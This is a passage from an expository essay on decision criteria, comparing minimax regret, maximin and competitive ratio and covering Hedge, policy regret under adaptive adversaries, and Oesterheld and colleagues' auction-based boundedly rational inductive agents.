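Minimax regret violates the third axiom but satisfies a property called independence. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent runs the procedure she has chosen or a fixed procedure H, which earns 0, 10 and 0. Her choice matters only if the coin selects it, so the coin seemingly should not change which procedure she prefers. P averaged with H earns 2.5, 7.5 and 2.5, while Q averaged with H earns 6, 7 and 3. Maximin chose P before but now chooses Q. The coin halves every regret, so minimax regret still chooses Q.

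Stoye (2011) makes this contrast precise by giving axioms for several criteria in a common framework, and finds that independence is the axiom that selects minimax regret over maximin. For a fixed menu, his axioms for minimax regret still require that the ranking be complete and transitive, that the labels of the states not matter, and that mixing two equally good options never make things worse. Independence applies only if every option on the menu is mixed in the same way. A further axiom allows an added option to change the ranking only if it is strictly the best in some state. R is strictly the best on problem 2, so the axiom allows adding it to change the ranking.

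Gulko and Leung replace this last axiom with one that allows an added option to matter only if it is strictly the worst in some state. The axioms then lead to a different criterion, maximin safety, which scores a procedure by its smallest lead over the worst procedure on the menu. P and Q tie at 0 when they are the only options. If a procedure that earns 4 on every problem joins them, P leads the worst procedure by 1 everywhere, while Q has no lead on problem 2, so P ranks higher. Gulko and Leung think that the choice between the two axioms, and therefore between the two benchmarks, depends on the person and the problem.

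### Whether menu dependence is a defect

One defence of menu dependence is that the menu shows what an agent could have achieved. If a new treatment would cure patients whom existing ones can't help, failing to use it leaves those patients worse off than they could have been. Manski defines regret as this loss of patient welfare, so it doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. The defence explains why adding R should increase the regrets of both P and Q on problem 2, but not why it should change which of the two is better, since both regrets increase by the same amount.

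A stronger defence is that the alternatives also have drawbacks. Anderson and Zachary prove that, when there are at least three options, a rule is equivalent to minimizing expected cost under some set of probabilities if it is a continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets and adding or altering a third option never changes its ranking of two others. Someone who ranks procedures by their regrets but rejects menu dependence must therefore accept a problem distribution. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) cites a related theorem that independence and the other standard axioms lead to expected utility if none of them refers to the menu. Neither result applies to maximin, because it ignores regret and violates independence.

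Defenders sometimes also appeal to psychology. Anderson and Zachary note that people may accept a lower average return to avoid discovering that another option would have been better. But the best-known effects of menus on choice don't support minimax regret. In an experiment that Gulko and Leung describe, 36 percent of 106 people chose a pen over $6 in cash. Another 115 people could also choose an uglier pen, and 46 percent of them chose the first pen, while 2 percent chose the uglier one. Adding a dominated option doesn't change the regret of any other option, so minimax regret can't explain this shift.

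We could also try to remove the difficulty by fixing the menu in advance. Statisticians usually include every feasible rule, so the benchmark in each state is what someone who knew the state would get. Nobody can then manipulate the result by adding a rule, because the menu already contains all the specialists. This works well when the choice is between two known treatments, but for general decision procedures it guarantees that the prize in every diagonal problem counts towards the benchmark. To use a narrower menu, we would need a reason to leave the specialists out. Nobody chose R either, so it isn't enough that nobody would choose them.

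Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, lists eight desirable properties of a decision criterion. No common criterion has all eight. His iterated version of minimax regret does, but only for decision problems that meet certain conditions, and he gives examples to show that these conditions are needed.

### Units, zeros and ratios

Minimax regret compares regrets across problems, so payoffs must be in the same unit on every problem. Multiplying problem 2's payoffs by ten, the correction that moved maximin from P to Q, raises Q's largest regret from 1 to 10, so minimax regret switches from Q to P. Any factor above 7 has the same effect. Minimax regret does not need a common zero across problems, whereas maximin needs both a common unit and a common zero.

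Computer scientists often use ratios, which remove the need for a common unit. The competitive ratio of a procedure on a problem is the benchmark's payoff divided by the procedure's, and the criterion picks the procedure whose largest ratio is smallest. P's ratios on the three original problems are 2.4, 1 and 1.2, while Q's are 1, 1.25 and 1, so the criterion picks Q. Multiplying the payoffs on problem 2 by ten doesn't change these ratios. Brafman and Tennenholtz describe the competitive ratio as the main measure for online algorithms, which must act before seeing all their input.

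A standard example is a skier who can rent equipment for $1 a day or buy it for $10 but doesn't know how many days she will ski. Suppose she plans to rent until day k and buy on that day. For any k up to 10, the worst outcome is that she buys and then never skis again. She has then spent k − 1 + 10 dollars when k dollars would have been enough, so her largest regret is $9. Since this is the same for every k up to 10, these plans tie under minimax regret. They differ in cost ratio, which is her spending divided by the lowest possible spending. Its worst-case value is (k + 9)/k, which falls from 10 if she buys on the first day to 1.9 if she buys on the tenth, so she minimizes it by waiting until day 10.

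Ratios, however, need a meaningful zero. If we add 95 to both payoffs on problem 1, P earns 100 and Q earns 107. P's largest ratio is then 1.2, from problem 3, while Q's is still 1.25, so P becomes the choice under the competitive ratio. If Q earns nothing on some problem where P earns one cent, Q's ratio there is infinite, and on the hopeless problem the ratio is undefined. The competitive ratio also depends on the menu. With R on the menu, the largest ratio is 2.8 for P and 3.5 for Q.

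The payoff scale matters even more because an agent's choices alone do not reveal which criterion it uses. Brafman and Tennenholtz consider policies that assign an action to each set of worlds the agent might consider possible. They prove that a policy fits maximin under some assignment of values if and only if it fits minimax regret under some assignment, and that the same holds for the competitive ratio. An observer who is free to choose the values could therefore describe the same agent as using any of the three criteria.

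### How the criteria compare in practice

Montiel Olea and colleagues give the example of a policy maker who has only estimates of a policy's effects in other countries. They assume that each estimate has normally distributed error, and that the policy's effect can differ between two countries by no more than a fixed multiple of how far apart their characteristics are. For some patterns of foreign effects, the policy could therefore either help or harm the policy maker's own country.

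In such problems every rule is admissible, even an absurd one. A rule that dominated another would have to adopt the policy at least as often as the other where the policy helps at home, and no more often where it harms. But the foreign data look the same in both cases, so the two rules must adopt the policy equally often. With normally distributed estimates, two rules can do this across the whole range of patterns only if they are practically identical. Maximin ignores the data here, so only minimax regret uses the estimates.

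Let k be the largest possible difference between the policy's effect at home and its effect in the most similar country, and let σ be the standard error of that country's estimate. If k is less than about 1.25σ, there is essentially one minimax-regret rule, which adopts the policy when a weighted sum of the estimates is positive. If k is larger, infinitely many rules are optimal, and the known ones give the policy to only part of the population for some values of the estimates.

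In an illustration based on real data, k is 18.75 and σ is 3.9. If the estimate from the most similar country is also 18.75, one optimal rule gives the policy to practically everyone, while another gives it to about 90 percent. Both have a largest regret of k/2, reached when the true effect in that country is zero and the effect at home is as large as it can be. Minimax regret therefore ranks the two rules equally, whatever their regret in other cases. Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest choosing the optimal rule that splits the population least often, but they don't advocate minimax regret itself.

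Anderson and Zachary simulated the criteria's average performance by drawing random costs between 0 and 1 for three options in two equally likely scenarios. Minimizing the highest cost gave an average cost of 0.3429, and minimax regret gave 0.3286. Choosing the option with the lowest average cost would give 0.325, so minimax regret came close to the best possible result without using the probabilities. This setting favours minimax regret, because with two scenarios it often chooses the same option as weighting the scenarios equally.

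Galeazzi and Galeazzi (2020), in *The ecological rationality of decision criteria*, ran a larger test. Each run consisted of 10,000 random games in which two players had between 2 and 15 actions and payoffs ranged from 0 to 50 or from 0 to 100. Both players received the same 2, 3 or 7 randomly drawn probability distributions over the opponent's actions. The expected-utility player averaged these distributions and maximized against the result, while the maximin player looked at the lowest expected payoff under any of them. There were two regret minimizers, one for each benchmark:

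- *Linear regret* compares an action with the best action in each state, and then averages over the states.
- *Nonlinear regret* compares an action's expected payoff with that of the best single action under the same distribution.

Linear and nonlinear regret can rank the same bets differently. Suppose a bag holds seven red marbles, one blue marble and two that could be either colour. A correct bet on blue pays 3 and a correct bet on red pays 1. The largest linear regret is 0.9 for both bets. The largest nonlinear regret is 0.2 for red and 0.6 for blue, so a nonlinear regret minimizer bets on red.

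In a sample run with three actions, seven distributions and payoffs up to 50, expected utility averaged 32.33 across the four types of opponent, linear regret 32.25, nonlinear regret 32.19 and maximin 31.79. With seven distributions and at least five actions, expected utility did best in all ten runs of every setting. Linear regret did best in all ten runs with two actions and two or three distributions, though its lead was rarely statistically significant. Galeazzi and Galeazzi also tested individual decisions against chance. When the true probabilities lay within the range of the given distributions, expected utility almost always came first and nonlinear regret second. When the true probabilities lay outside that range, the results resembled those for games.

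These simulations score each criterion by its average over randomly generated problems, which assumes a problem distribution. Because payoffs are drawn independently from a fixed range, one problem rarely matters far more than the others. The results favour minimax regret over maximin for someone who expects problems of that kind, but they aren't evidence about whether she should expect them.

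## Randomized choice and the benchmark for regret

In the previous section, every deterministic procedure had a regret of $1,000 on the two-box problem built from that procedure, because the organizer could compute the procedure's choice. If the procedure tosses a coin, the organizer can compute only the probability of each choice. How much randomizing helps the agent depends on what the organizer does with that probability and on the benchmark for the agent's regret.

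### Ten thousand adversarial offers

In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, the sure option pays 1/2, and the other option pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the sure option and 0 otherwise. Suppose a deterministic agent faces the offer T times and takes the sure option k times. It earns k/2, because the other option never pays an agent that takes it. Now compare this with the best single option over the whole sequence, keeping the payoffs in every round as they were. The sure option would have paid T/2. The other option would have paid k, since it was worth 1 in each of the k rounds when the agent turned it down. The agent's regret is therefore

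max(T/2, k) − k/2

If k is at most T/2, this equals T/2 − k/2, which is at least T/4. If k is larger, it equals k/2, which is more than T/4. Every deterministic agent therefore has a regret of at least T/4, however it learns from earlier rounds. With 10,000 rounds the figures are:

| Rounds on the sure option | Agent earns | Best fixed option would have paid | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
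| 5,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |

An agent that always takes the sure option earns as much as any deterministic agent can, yet it has the same regret as an agent that earns nothing. The agent with the lowest regret earns half as much as the one that always takes the sure option. The learning agents that Oesterheld and colleagues study eventually take the sure option almost every time, so their regret approaches the highest regret in the table.

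The same difficulty arises without a sure option. In an environment like the one Lattimore and Hutter built, which pays 1 only for the option the agent rejects, a deterministic agent earns nothing in 10,000 rounds, while at least one of two options would have paid 5,000 or more. Computer scientists usually credit such examples to the information theorist Thomas Cover. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) uses a randomized learner because of them. When the environment can react to earlier choices, no deterministic learner can guarantee sublinear regret, meaning regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

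### Hannan's rule and the Hedge algorithm

Over a long sequence, a randomized rule can earn on average at least as much as an agent who knew in advance how often each outcome would occur and chose the best single option for those frequencies. According to *Conditional Universal Consistency*, Blackwell and Hannan designed the first such rules in 1956 and 1957. Every rule with this guarantee must sometimes randomize.

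Hannan's strategies "play against the past" by favouring the option that would have done best so far. Without randomization, this fails in Cover's example, because the agent's choice can be predicted from the record of past rewards. If the agent breaks ties in favour of option A, it chooses A, then B, then A again, and earns nothing each time. Hannan added a random amount to the record before picking the leader, so someone who knows the record cannot be sure which option the agent will pick when the totals are close.

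Chen (1997) describes the benchmark in *Applications of Play Against Past Strategies in Repetitions of a Game* as the best simple strategy for someone who knows how often the opponent has made each move. Gilliland reports in *Approximation to Bayes Risk in Sequences of Non-Finite Decision Problems* that the average shortfall against this benchmark shrinks in proportion to 1/√n over n rounds, whatever the opponent does.

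Hedge is a later algorithm that works with explicit probabilities. Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems*, set out its steps. For N options with payoffs between 0 and 1, let the loss of an option be 1 minus its payoff. The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. Give every option a weight of 1.
2. Choose an option at random, with a probability equal to its share of the total weight.
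3. Observe the loss of every option, including those not chosen.
4. Multiply each option's weight by e^(−η × loss), and return to step 2 for the next round.

The positive number η controls how fast the agent learns. To see how well this works, let L be the total loss of the best option over T rounds and H the total expected loss of Hedge. The best option's final weight is e^(−ηL), so the total weight of all the options is at least that large. The total weight also shrinks quickly whenever Hedge expects a large loss. A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, implies that the final total is at most N × e^(−ηH + η²T/8). Combining the two limits and taking logarithms gives

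H − L ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The first term accounts for the regret from learning slowly which option is best, and the second for the regret from reacting too strongly to single rounds. Their sum is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), where it equals √((T/2) ln N).

With 10,000 rounds and two options, η is about 0.0235, so an option with the maximum loss in a round keeps about 97.7 percent of its weight. Hedge's regret is at most about 59, compared with at least 2,500 for any deterministic agent in the Simplified Adversarial Offer. Even with 1,000 options, the bound is only about 186.

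The guarantee holds even if the environment knows the agent's program and its probabilities in every round, as long as it fixes the payoffs before it learns how the coin lands. If the environment can see the toss first, it can treat the result as the agent's choice. The formula with k then applies to every sequence of tosses, so the regret is again at least 2,500.

Randomizing can also help in a single decision. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues give the example of a player who wins M if two pennies match and loses M if they don't. If she picks a side without randomizing, her worst result is a loss of M. If she picks at random and her opponent cannot see or predict the result, her expected payoff is 0 whatever he does.

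They also use Hedge to choose a mixture of statistical rules. At each step, the algorithm finds the case that is worst for the current mixture and lowers the weight of rules that do badly in that case. It then outputs the average of the mixtures from all the steps. With ten rules and losses between 0 and 1, 1,843 steps are enough to bring the worst-case loss within 0.05 of the lowest possible. The best mixture is seldom uniform. In their application, a policymaker chooses where to run an experiment, and picking every site with equal probability usually isn't close to optimal.

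### What the organizer does with the probability

An organizer can respond to a randomizing agent in several ways. Let p be the probability that the agent takes the opaque box, and consider three organizers:

- One follows the rule stated by Skalse, under which the opaque box is empty if the theory permits taking it at all. It therefore holds $2,000 only if p is 0.
- A threshold organizer puts $2,000 in the box if p is below 1/2, and leaves it empty otherwise.
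- An independent organizer fills the box with probability 1 − p, using a separate random draw. She could do this by running the agent's program once with a fresh coin and filling the box if that run takes the transparent one.

The agent's expected payoff is $1,000 × (1 − p), plus p times the expected contents of the opaque box. The benchmark is the expected value of the better box. To the nearest dollar, this gives:

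| p | Skalse's rule: payoff | Skalse's rule: regret | Threshold: payoff | Threshold: regret | Independent draw: payoff | Independent draw: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.01 | $990 | $10 | $1,010 | $990 | $1,010 | $970 |
| 0.25 | $750 | $250 | $1,250 | $750 | $1,125 | $375 |
| 0.49 | $510 | $490 | $1,490 | $510 | $1,010 | $10 |
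| 0.5 | $500 | $500 | $500 | $500 | $1,000 | $0 |
| 1 | $0 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

Under Skalse's rule, taking the opaque box with a probability p of 1 percent reduces regret from $1,000 to $10, because the box is then empty and the benchmark no longer includes the $2,000. Lowering p to 0.1 percent reduces regret to $1. No choice of p is best, because regret approaches zero as p does but jumps to $1,000 when p reaches zero. An agent that always takes the transparent box still earns more, but lowering p can make the difference arbitrarily small.

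Regret is harder to reduce against the threshold organizer. If p is below 1/2, the opaque box is full and the agent's regret is $1,000 × (1 − p), which is more than $500. If p is 1/2 or more, the box is empty and regret is $1,000 × p, which is at least $500. By randomizing, the agent can halve the regret of a deterministic procedure but can't reduce it further.

With the independent organizer, both boxes are worth $1,000 on average when p = 1/2, so the agent has no regret compared with someone who knows the probability of a full box but not its contents. Someone who could look inside before choosing would get $2,000 half the time and $1,000 otherwise, or $1,500 on average. Compared with that person, the agent's regret is $500 at p = 1/2 and higher at any other p.

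The threshold organizer's $500 minimum is consistent with Hedge's guarantee, which covers an organizer who knows p, because the two results use different benchmarks. The $500 comes from comparing the agent with the better box in each round, whereas Hedge's guarantee compares it with one box kept for every round. If the agent runs Hedge against the threshold organizer, p rises whenever the box is full and falls whenever it is empty, so p stays close to 1/2 and the box is full in about half the rounds. The agent earns about $1,500 in a round with a full box and $500 in a round with an empty one, for an average of about $1,000. Given the same contents, always taking the same box, whichever it was, would also have averaged about $1,000. Over 10,000 rounds, the guarantee limits the agent's shortfall against the better fixed choice to about $12 a round.

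### Lower regret for less money

Reducing an agent's regret can also reduce its payoff. With the independent organizer, the agent earns the most, $1,125, at p = 1/4, where its regret is $375. Raising p to 1/2 eliminates the regret but lowers the payoff to $1,000. With the threshold organizer, raising p from 0.49 to 0.5 reduces the regret by $10, from $510 to $500, but lowers the payoff by $990, from $1,490 to $500.

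Regret falls in these cases because the alternative gets worse. When p rises from 1/4 to 1/2, the opaque box's expected contents fall from $1,500 to $1,000, so the benchmark falls by $500 while the agent's payoff falls by only $125.

Repetition doesn't solve the problem. Over 10,000 rounds against the threshold organizer, an agent that keeps p at 0.49 earns $14.9 million, while one that runs Hedge earns about $10 million. Hedge has almost no regret, but the first agent has a regret of $5.1 million, because always taking the opaque box would have paid $20 million if the organizer had kept filling it.

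Oesterheld and colleagues give a version of Newcomb's problem in which minimizing regret leads to the lowest possible payoff. Let q be the probability that the agent chooses option a₁. Option a₁ pays 1/4 + q/2, and option a₂ pays q/4 more. The agent's expected payoff is 1/4 + q/2 + q(1 − q)/4, and its regret is q²/4. Both increase with q, so an agent that minimizes regret never chooses a₁ and earns 1/4. It would earn 3/4 by always choosing a₁, but its regret would then be 1/4 instead of zero.

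The competitive ratio is 4/3 for the first agent and 1 for the second, so it ranks the two agents in the same order as regret does. If both options instead have a payoff of 1/4 + q/2, every agent has zero regret, even though an agent that always chooses a₁ gets three times the payoff of one that never does.

A causal decision theorist could defend choosing a₂ in the first version. Once the payoffs are fixed, a₂ pays at least as much as a₁, just as taking both boxes always pays $1,000 more in the original Newcomb's problem. Standard regret rests on the same reasoning, because it changes the agent's choice while holding the payoffs fixed. The defence is less persuasive for someone selecting a procedure in advance, since the payoffs will depend on which procedure she selects. If she selects the regret minimizer, she will get 1/4 when she could have had 3/4.

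### Letting the environment react to the alternative

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, raise a similar objection in a setting without predictors. Their agent chooses an action in each round and sees only the loss from that action, while the environment can base each round's losses on the agent's earlier actions. Standard regret, which computer scientists call external regret, compares the agent with an alternative that plays different actions while the environment still reacts to the original ones, a situation no agent could be in.

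An algorithm can also have low regret against this benchmark because its own actions increase the alternatives' losses. Suppose that after one particular action, the environment gives every action a loss of 1 in the next round. An agent that keeps choosing this action loses about 1 per round, but its regret stops growing because the benchmark evaluates the alternatives on the agent's own history, where they lose just as much.

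Arora and colleagues instead propose *policy regret*. This is the agent's expected total loss minus the total loss of the best alternative, where each alternative plays its own actions from the first round and the environment reacts to them. The agent in the example has large policy regret, because an alternative that avoided the harmful action would have escaped the losses. If past actions don't affect later losses, policy regret equals standard regret.

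We can extend this idea to problems in which the environment responds to a prediction. Suppose that if an agent had followed a different rule, the organizer would have consulted that rule instead. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, always choosing the risky option would then earn nothing, so an agent that always takes the sure option has no policy regret over 10,000 rounds. An agent that takes the sure option half the time has a policy regret of 2,500, even though its standard regret was lower.

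On a single problem, this benchmark is the same for every procedure, so ranking procedures by policy regret gives the same order as ranking them by payoff. With the independent organizer, if the alternatives include every randomized rule, the benchmark is the $1,125 earned at p = 1/4. Choosing p = 1/2 and always taking the transparent box each earn $1,000, so both have a policy regret of $125. If only deterministic rules are available, the benchmark is $1,000 and always taking the transparent box has no policy regret. The extra $1,000 that a rival could collect in Skalse's problem no longer counts, because the organizer would have consulted the rival's rule instead.

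### Mistakes that an agent cannot undo

Low policy regret is harder to guarantee. Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm, even a randomized one, can guarantee sublinear policy regret if the environment's memory is unlimited. A counterexample uses any action that the algorithm chooses in the first round with some probability r > 0. Every action has zero loss in the first round. If the agent chose that action, every action has a loss of 1 in each later round. Otherwise, all losses remain zero.

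The agent's expected loss is r × (T − 1), while always playing a different action incurs no loss. With two actions, the agent chooses one of them first with probability at least 1/2, so its policy regret over 10,000 rounds is about 5,000 or more in an environment that punishes that action. Its standard regret is zero, because all actions incur the same loss in every round. Standard regret does not count the irreversible mistake, just as strong asymptotic optimality did not count the loss to an agent that had destroyed itself.

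The environment in this proof uses only one fact about the algorithm, its most likely first move. Arora and colleagues also describe an environment that uses the whole algorithm, in this case EXP3, a relative of Hedge for agents that see only the losses of the actions they choose. The environment repeats EXP3's calculations and gives each action a loss equal to the probability that EXP3 will choose it. The probabilities approach equality, so with two actions EXP3 keeps losing about 1/2 per round. If the agent instead always played one action, the environment's calculations would assign that action less and less probability, and the agent's total loss would grow sublinearly. This is a diagonal problem for a randomized algorithm. Randomization keeps EXP3's standard regret low here, but its policy regret is linear.

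Guarantees return if each round's losses depend only on the current action and the last m actions. A fee for changing actions is an example with m = 1. The algorithm then makes its decisions in batches. It chooses an action, repeats it for τ rounds, where τ is larger than m, and learns only from the average loss over the batch. After the first m rounds of a batch, everything the environment remembers is the repeated action, so the losses are those that playing this action from the start would have produced. Only the first m rounds can differ. If the original algorithm has a standard regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret of the new one is at most

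τ × R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ

Longer batches reduce the effect of earlier actions but leave the algorithm fewer decisions to learn from. If R(J) grows in proportion to √J, a batch length proportional to T^(1/3) gives a policy regret that grows no faster than T^(2/3). The agent doesn't have to know m, although a larger m weakens the guarantee. For EXP3 with two actions and m = 1, the main term of the bound is about 1,980 over 10,000 rounds and about 42,700 over a million. Per round, that term falls from about 0.2 to 0.04, a much slower improvement than Hedge's against a fixed alternative.

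In 2012 nobody knew whether a better rate was possible. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) reports that later work on penalties for switching actions showed that regret growth of T^(2/3) is unavoidable when agents see only their own losses.

Later research has kept the idea but restricted the environment in different ways. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026), an opponent responds to the learner's last m policies, so repeating one policy for m episodes reveals the opponent's settled response to it. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) allows unlimited memory but limits the total size of the environment's reactions to an amount proportional to √T. A switching fee can violate this limit because it may change the losses sharply. The trap in the first round violates both restrictions because one early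 choice changes the losses in every later round.

### When the two kinds of regret agree

The 2018 paper on repeated games gives an example in which standard regret and policy regret conflict. If an agent played the same action in the last two rounds, it earns 1/2 for repeating that action and 1 for switching. If its last two actions differed, it earns nothing. An agent that never switches earns 1/2 per round and has no policy regret. But its standard regret is 1/2 per round, because a different action would have earned 1 in each round given the same history.

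Arora, Dinitz and colleagues claim that, with these payoffs, low standard regret always means high policy regret, and vice versa. This is too strong for the payoffs as described. An agent with two actions could switch every second round and earn 1 and 0 alternately, which also averages 1/2. Given its history, either fixed action would have averaged only 3/8, so its standard regret is negative. It also has no significant policy regret. The example shows a conflict for the agent that never switches, but not for every agent.

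They also prove that the conflict disappears when two stable learning algorithms play each other. An algorithm is stable if changing a few of the opponent's recent moves has little effect on its probabilities, as with Hedge and EXP3. If both players' algorithms are stable and have low standard regret, they also have low policy regret. This is reassuring for someone who expects to meet other learners of this kind, but it doesn't apply to the threshold organizer, who fills or empties the box in response to a tiny change in p.

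### Whether an agent should have to randomize

Hedge's guarantee requires a source of randomness that the environment can't predict. Oesterheld and colleagues think artificial agents almost always have one in practice. To predict such an agent, an adversary would need not only its source code but also the exact state of the machine and any unpredictable input it receives, for example from a video feed or a hardware random number generator.

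They nevertheless object to a theory of rationality that requires independent randomization, because an agent might not have access to it, and a theory of choice should assume as little as possible about the problems an agent faces. An agent can still flip a coin when it helps, but it would be odd to call an agent without one irrational for always taking the sure 1/2 on the Simplified Adversarial Offer.

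The option to randomize can also protect a decision-maker from someone who selects her evidence. In *Identification Design*, Rosenthal (2026) considers a researcher who knows all the data and decides which true statistics to disclose to a policymaker. The policymaker treats every possibility consistent with those statistics as plausible. In one example, the full data show an average outcome of 0.25 without treatment and 0.125 with it, so the policymaker would not treat. If the researcher conceals which of two patient groups each person belonged to, the worst possible averages are 0.05 without treatment and 0.10 with it, and a policymaker who uses maximin chooses the treatment. In models of this kind, the researcher can lead such a policymaker to choose any treatment, whatever the full data show.

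The researcher has the same power under minimax regret if the policymaker must pick a single treatment rather than randomize. Suppose outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and the researcher discloses nothing informative. Any treatment could give 0 while another gives 1, so every treatment has a maximum regret of 1. The researcher then gets the treatment he wants if the policymaker breaks the tie in his favour.

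If the policymaker may randomize, she can choose each of k treatments with probability 1/k, which limits her largest regret to at most (k − 1)/k, or 1/2 when there are two treatments. Suppose treatment A in fact gives everyone an outcome of 0 and every other treatment gives 1. Any honest disclosure is consistent with this truth, so A's largest regret is 1 whatever the researcher reveals. The equal mixture's largest regret is always lower, so the policymaker never chooses A with certainty.

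Rosenthal's result shows that a researcher can't always lead a policymaker who randomizes to any treatment the researcher chooses, though selective disclosure may still mislead the policymaker in less extreme cases. This protection also requires the policymaker to let chance decide which treatment to adopt, which Rosenthal notes real policymakers don't typically do.

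## Guarantees relative to a set of hypotheses

Hedge's guarantee compares an agent with a fixed option, and policy regret compares it with a different rule. Both comparisons require specifying what the agent would have earned by choosing differently. Oesterheld and colleagues use only the rewards an agent actually receives. Their criterion requires the agent to earn at least the reward predicted by each hypothesis in a stated set, unless it has followed that hypothesis often enough to find the predictions false. This is much weaker than requiring the agent to be best on every problem, and a program can meet the criterion even on problems built from that program.

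### Promises and tests

The agent faces an endless sequence of decision problems, each with finitely many options. In each round it chooses an option and estimates the reward it is about to get, then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis has the same form as an agent. In each round it recommends an option and gives a figure for the reward, called its promise. The hypothesis set can be almost anything, such as all programs of up to eight megabytes or all rules computable within some time limit.

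An agent meets the criterion, and counts as a *boundedly rational inductive agent*, if it satisfies two conditions:

- *No overestimation.* The agent's estimates, averaged over all rounds so far, do not exceed its average reward in the limit.
- *Coverage.* A hypothesis *outpromises* the agent in a round if its promise is higher than the agent's estimate. If a hypothesis does this in infinitely many rounds, the agent must keep testing it, which means choosing what it recommends. The hypothesis's record is the sum of reward minus promise over the tests, and in the rounds where it outpromises the agent this record must fall towards minus infinity.

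Either condition is easy to meet alone. An agent that always estimates 1 covers every hypothesis, because no hypothesis can predict a higher reward, and an agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates. To meet both, the agent has to obtain rewards as high as those credible hypotheses predict.

In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, one hypothesis might always recommend the sure option and promise 1/2. Every test pays 1/2, so its record stays at 0, and the agent may estimate less than 1/2 in only finitely many rounds. Because the agent must not overestimate, its average reward must then be at least 1/2 in the limit. The risky option pays nothing whenever the agent takes it, so the share of rounds in which the agent takes the sure option must approach 1. Another hypothesis might recommend the risky option and promise 1. It outpromises the agent forever, but its record falls by 1 with every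 test, so the agent may keep rejecting it as long as the agent occasionally tests it again.

The criterion also handles facts that an agent can't compute. Suppose that in round t one option pays the 2^t-th binary digit of π, while the other pays a known amount x. One hypothesis recommends the known amount and promises x. Another recommends the digit and promises slightly less than 1/2. If the agent can't predict the digits better than chance, tests of the second hypothesis pay 1/2 on average, which is more than it promises, so its record rises. The agent must therefore come to earn at least the larger of 1/2 and x, which requires choosing the digit when x is below 1/2 and the known amount when x is above 1/2. Standard Bayesian theory instead requires the agent to calculate the digit.

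### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by giving each hypothesis an account with a balance of 0 and holding an auction in every round:

1. Each hypothesis bids its promise or its balance, whichever is smaller.
2. The agent follows the recommendation of the highest bidder and takes the winning bid as its own estimate.
3. The winner's account pays the bid and receives the reward.
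4. Every account receives a small allowance. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, but the average amount handed out per round goes to zero.

For example, let Safe be the hypothesis that promises 1/2 for the sure option in the Simplified Adversarial Offer, and let Risky be the one that promises 1 for the other option. Each receives an allowance of 1/n in round n, and ties go to Safe. Risky's first six wins come in rounds 2, 4, 7, 12, 20 and 33. Each time it wins, it loses its bid and cannot win again until its new allowances add up to more than 1/2. The gaps between its wins grow by roughly 65 percent each time, so Risky wins only 17 of the first 10,000 rounds. The agent earns 4,991.5 over those rounds, and no deterministic agent could earn more than 5,000.

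The accounts also show why the two conditions hold in general. The agent's total overestimate is the sum of the winning bids minus the sum of the rewards, which equals the hypotheses' combined losses. These losses can't exceed the hypotheses' allowances, which total about 19.6 over 10,000 rounds in the example, or 0.002 per round. Coverage holds because a hypothesis that keeps outpromising the agent must have too little money to back its promises. Since its allowances grow without limit in total, it must have lost an unlimited amount on its tests.

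### What the agent is sure to earn

The argument about the sure 1/2 generalizes. Suppose that in each round t some option yields a reward of at least L(t), and that the hypotheses in the set have enough time to identify this option and compute L(t). Then, by Theorem 3 in the paper, the agent's average reward is at least the average of L(t) in the limit. The proof uses the hypothesis that recommends this option and promises L(t), since its record can never become negative.

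L(t) resembles a security level, but the theorem doesn't require a specified class of problems. It holds for any sequence of problems and rewards, including problems built from the agent's own program. On repeated versions of the problem that Skalse would build from that program, the agent comes to average $1,000, the most it can get on that problem.

The floor also applies only to rounds in which the agent takes the option. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 whenever the agent does it, so the agent learns to one-box without ever having to consider what both boxes would have paid on the same occasion. Causal decision theorists will object to this for the same reason they object to evidential decision theory, which generally leads to the same choices in such problems.

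The guarantee holds only in the limit and gives no bound on how long this takes. The agent also learns to maximize the current round's reward, regardless of the effect on later problems. Endless exploration is again a danger, because the agent must keep testing any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's own estimates. If one such test ruins the agent, so that every later option yields a reward of 0, the agent still meets the criterion, because its estimates fall to 0 and any hypothesis that promises more builds up a bad record.

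Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when two agents that meet the criterion play each other, they can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each player more than she could guarantee herself with a single fixed action. In the prisoner's dilemma between twins described earlier, defecting guarantees $1,000, so they might average almost $1,000,000 each by nearly always cooperating, or barely more than $1,000 each by nearly always defecting. The criterion is better than a theory that forbids cooperation, but someone who adopts it can't use it to predict which outcome she will get.

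### Why the agent cannot be one of its own hypotheses

Suppose the hypothesis set contains every rule that a computer can run within a certain time limit, which may grow from round to round. The auction needs slightly more time than this, by a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly. By Theorem 2, no agent that meets the criterion can run within the time limit that defines its hypotheses if, in infinitely many rounds, it has at least two options and estimates less than 1.

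The proof is a diagonal construction applied to the hypothesis set instead of the problem class. If the agent ran within the limit, so would a hypothesis that computes what the agent will choose, recommends something else, and promises 1. This hypothesis would outpromise the agent infinitely often. The agent could never test it, because testing it requires following its recommendation, which always differs from the agent's choice. The agent would therefore fail the coverage condition.

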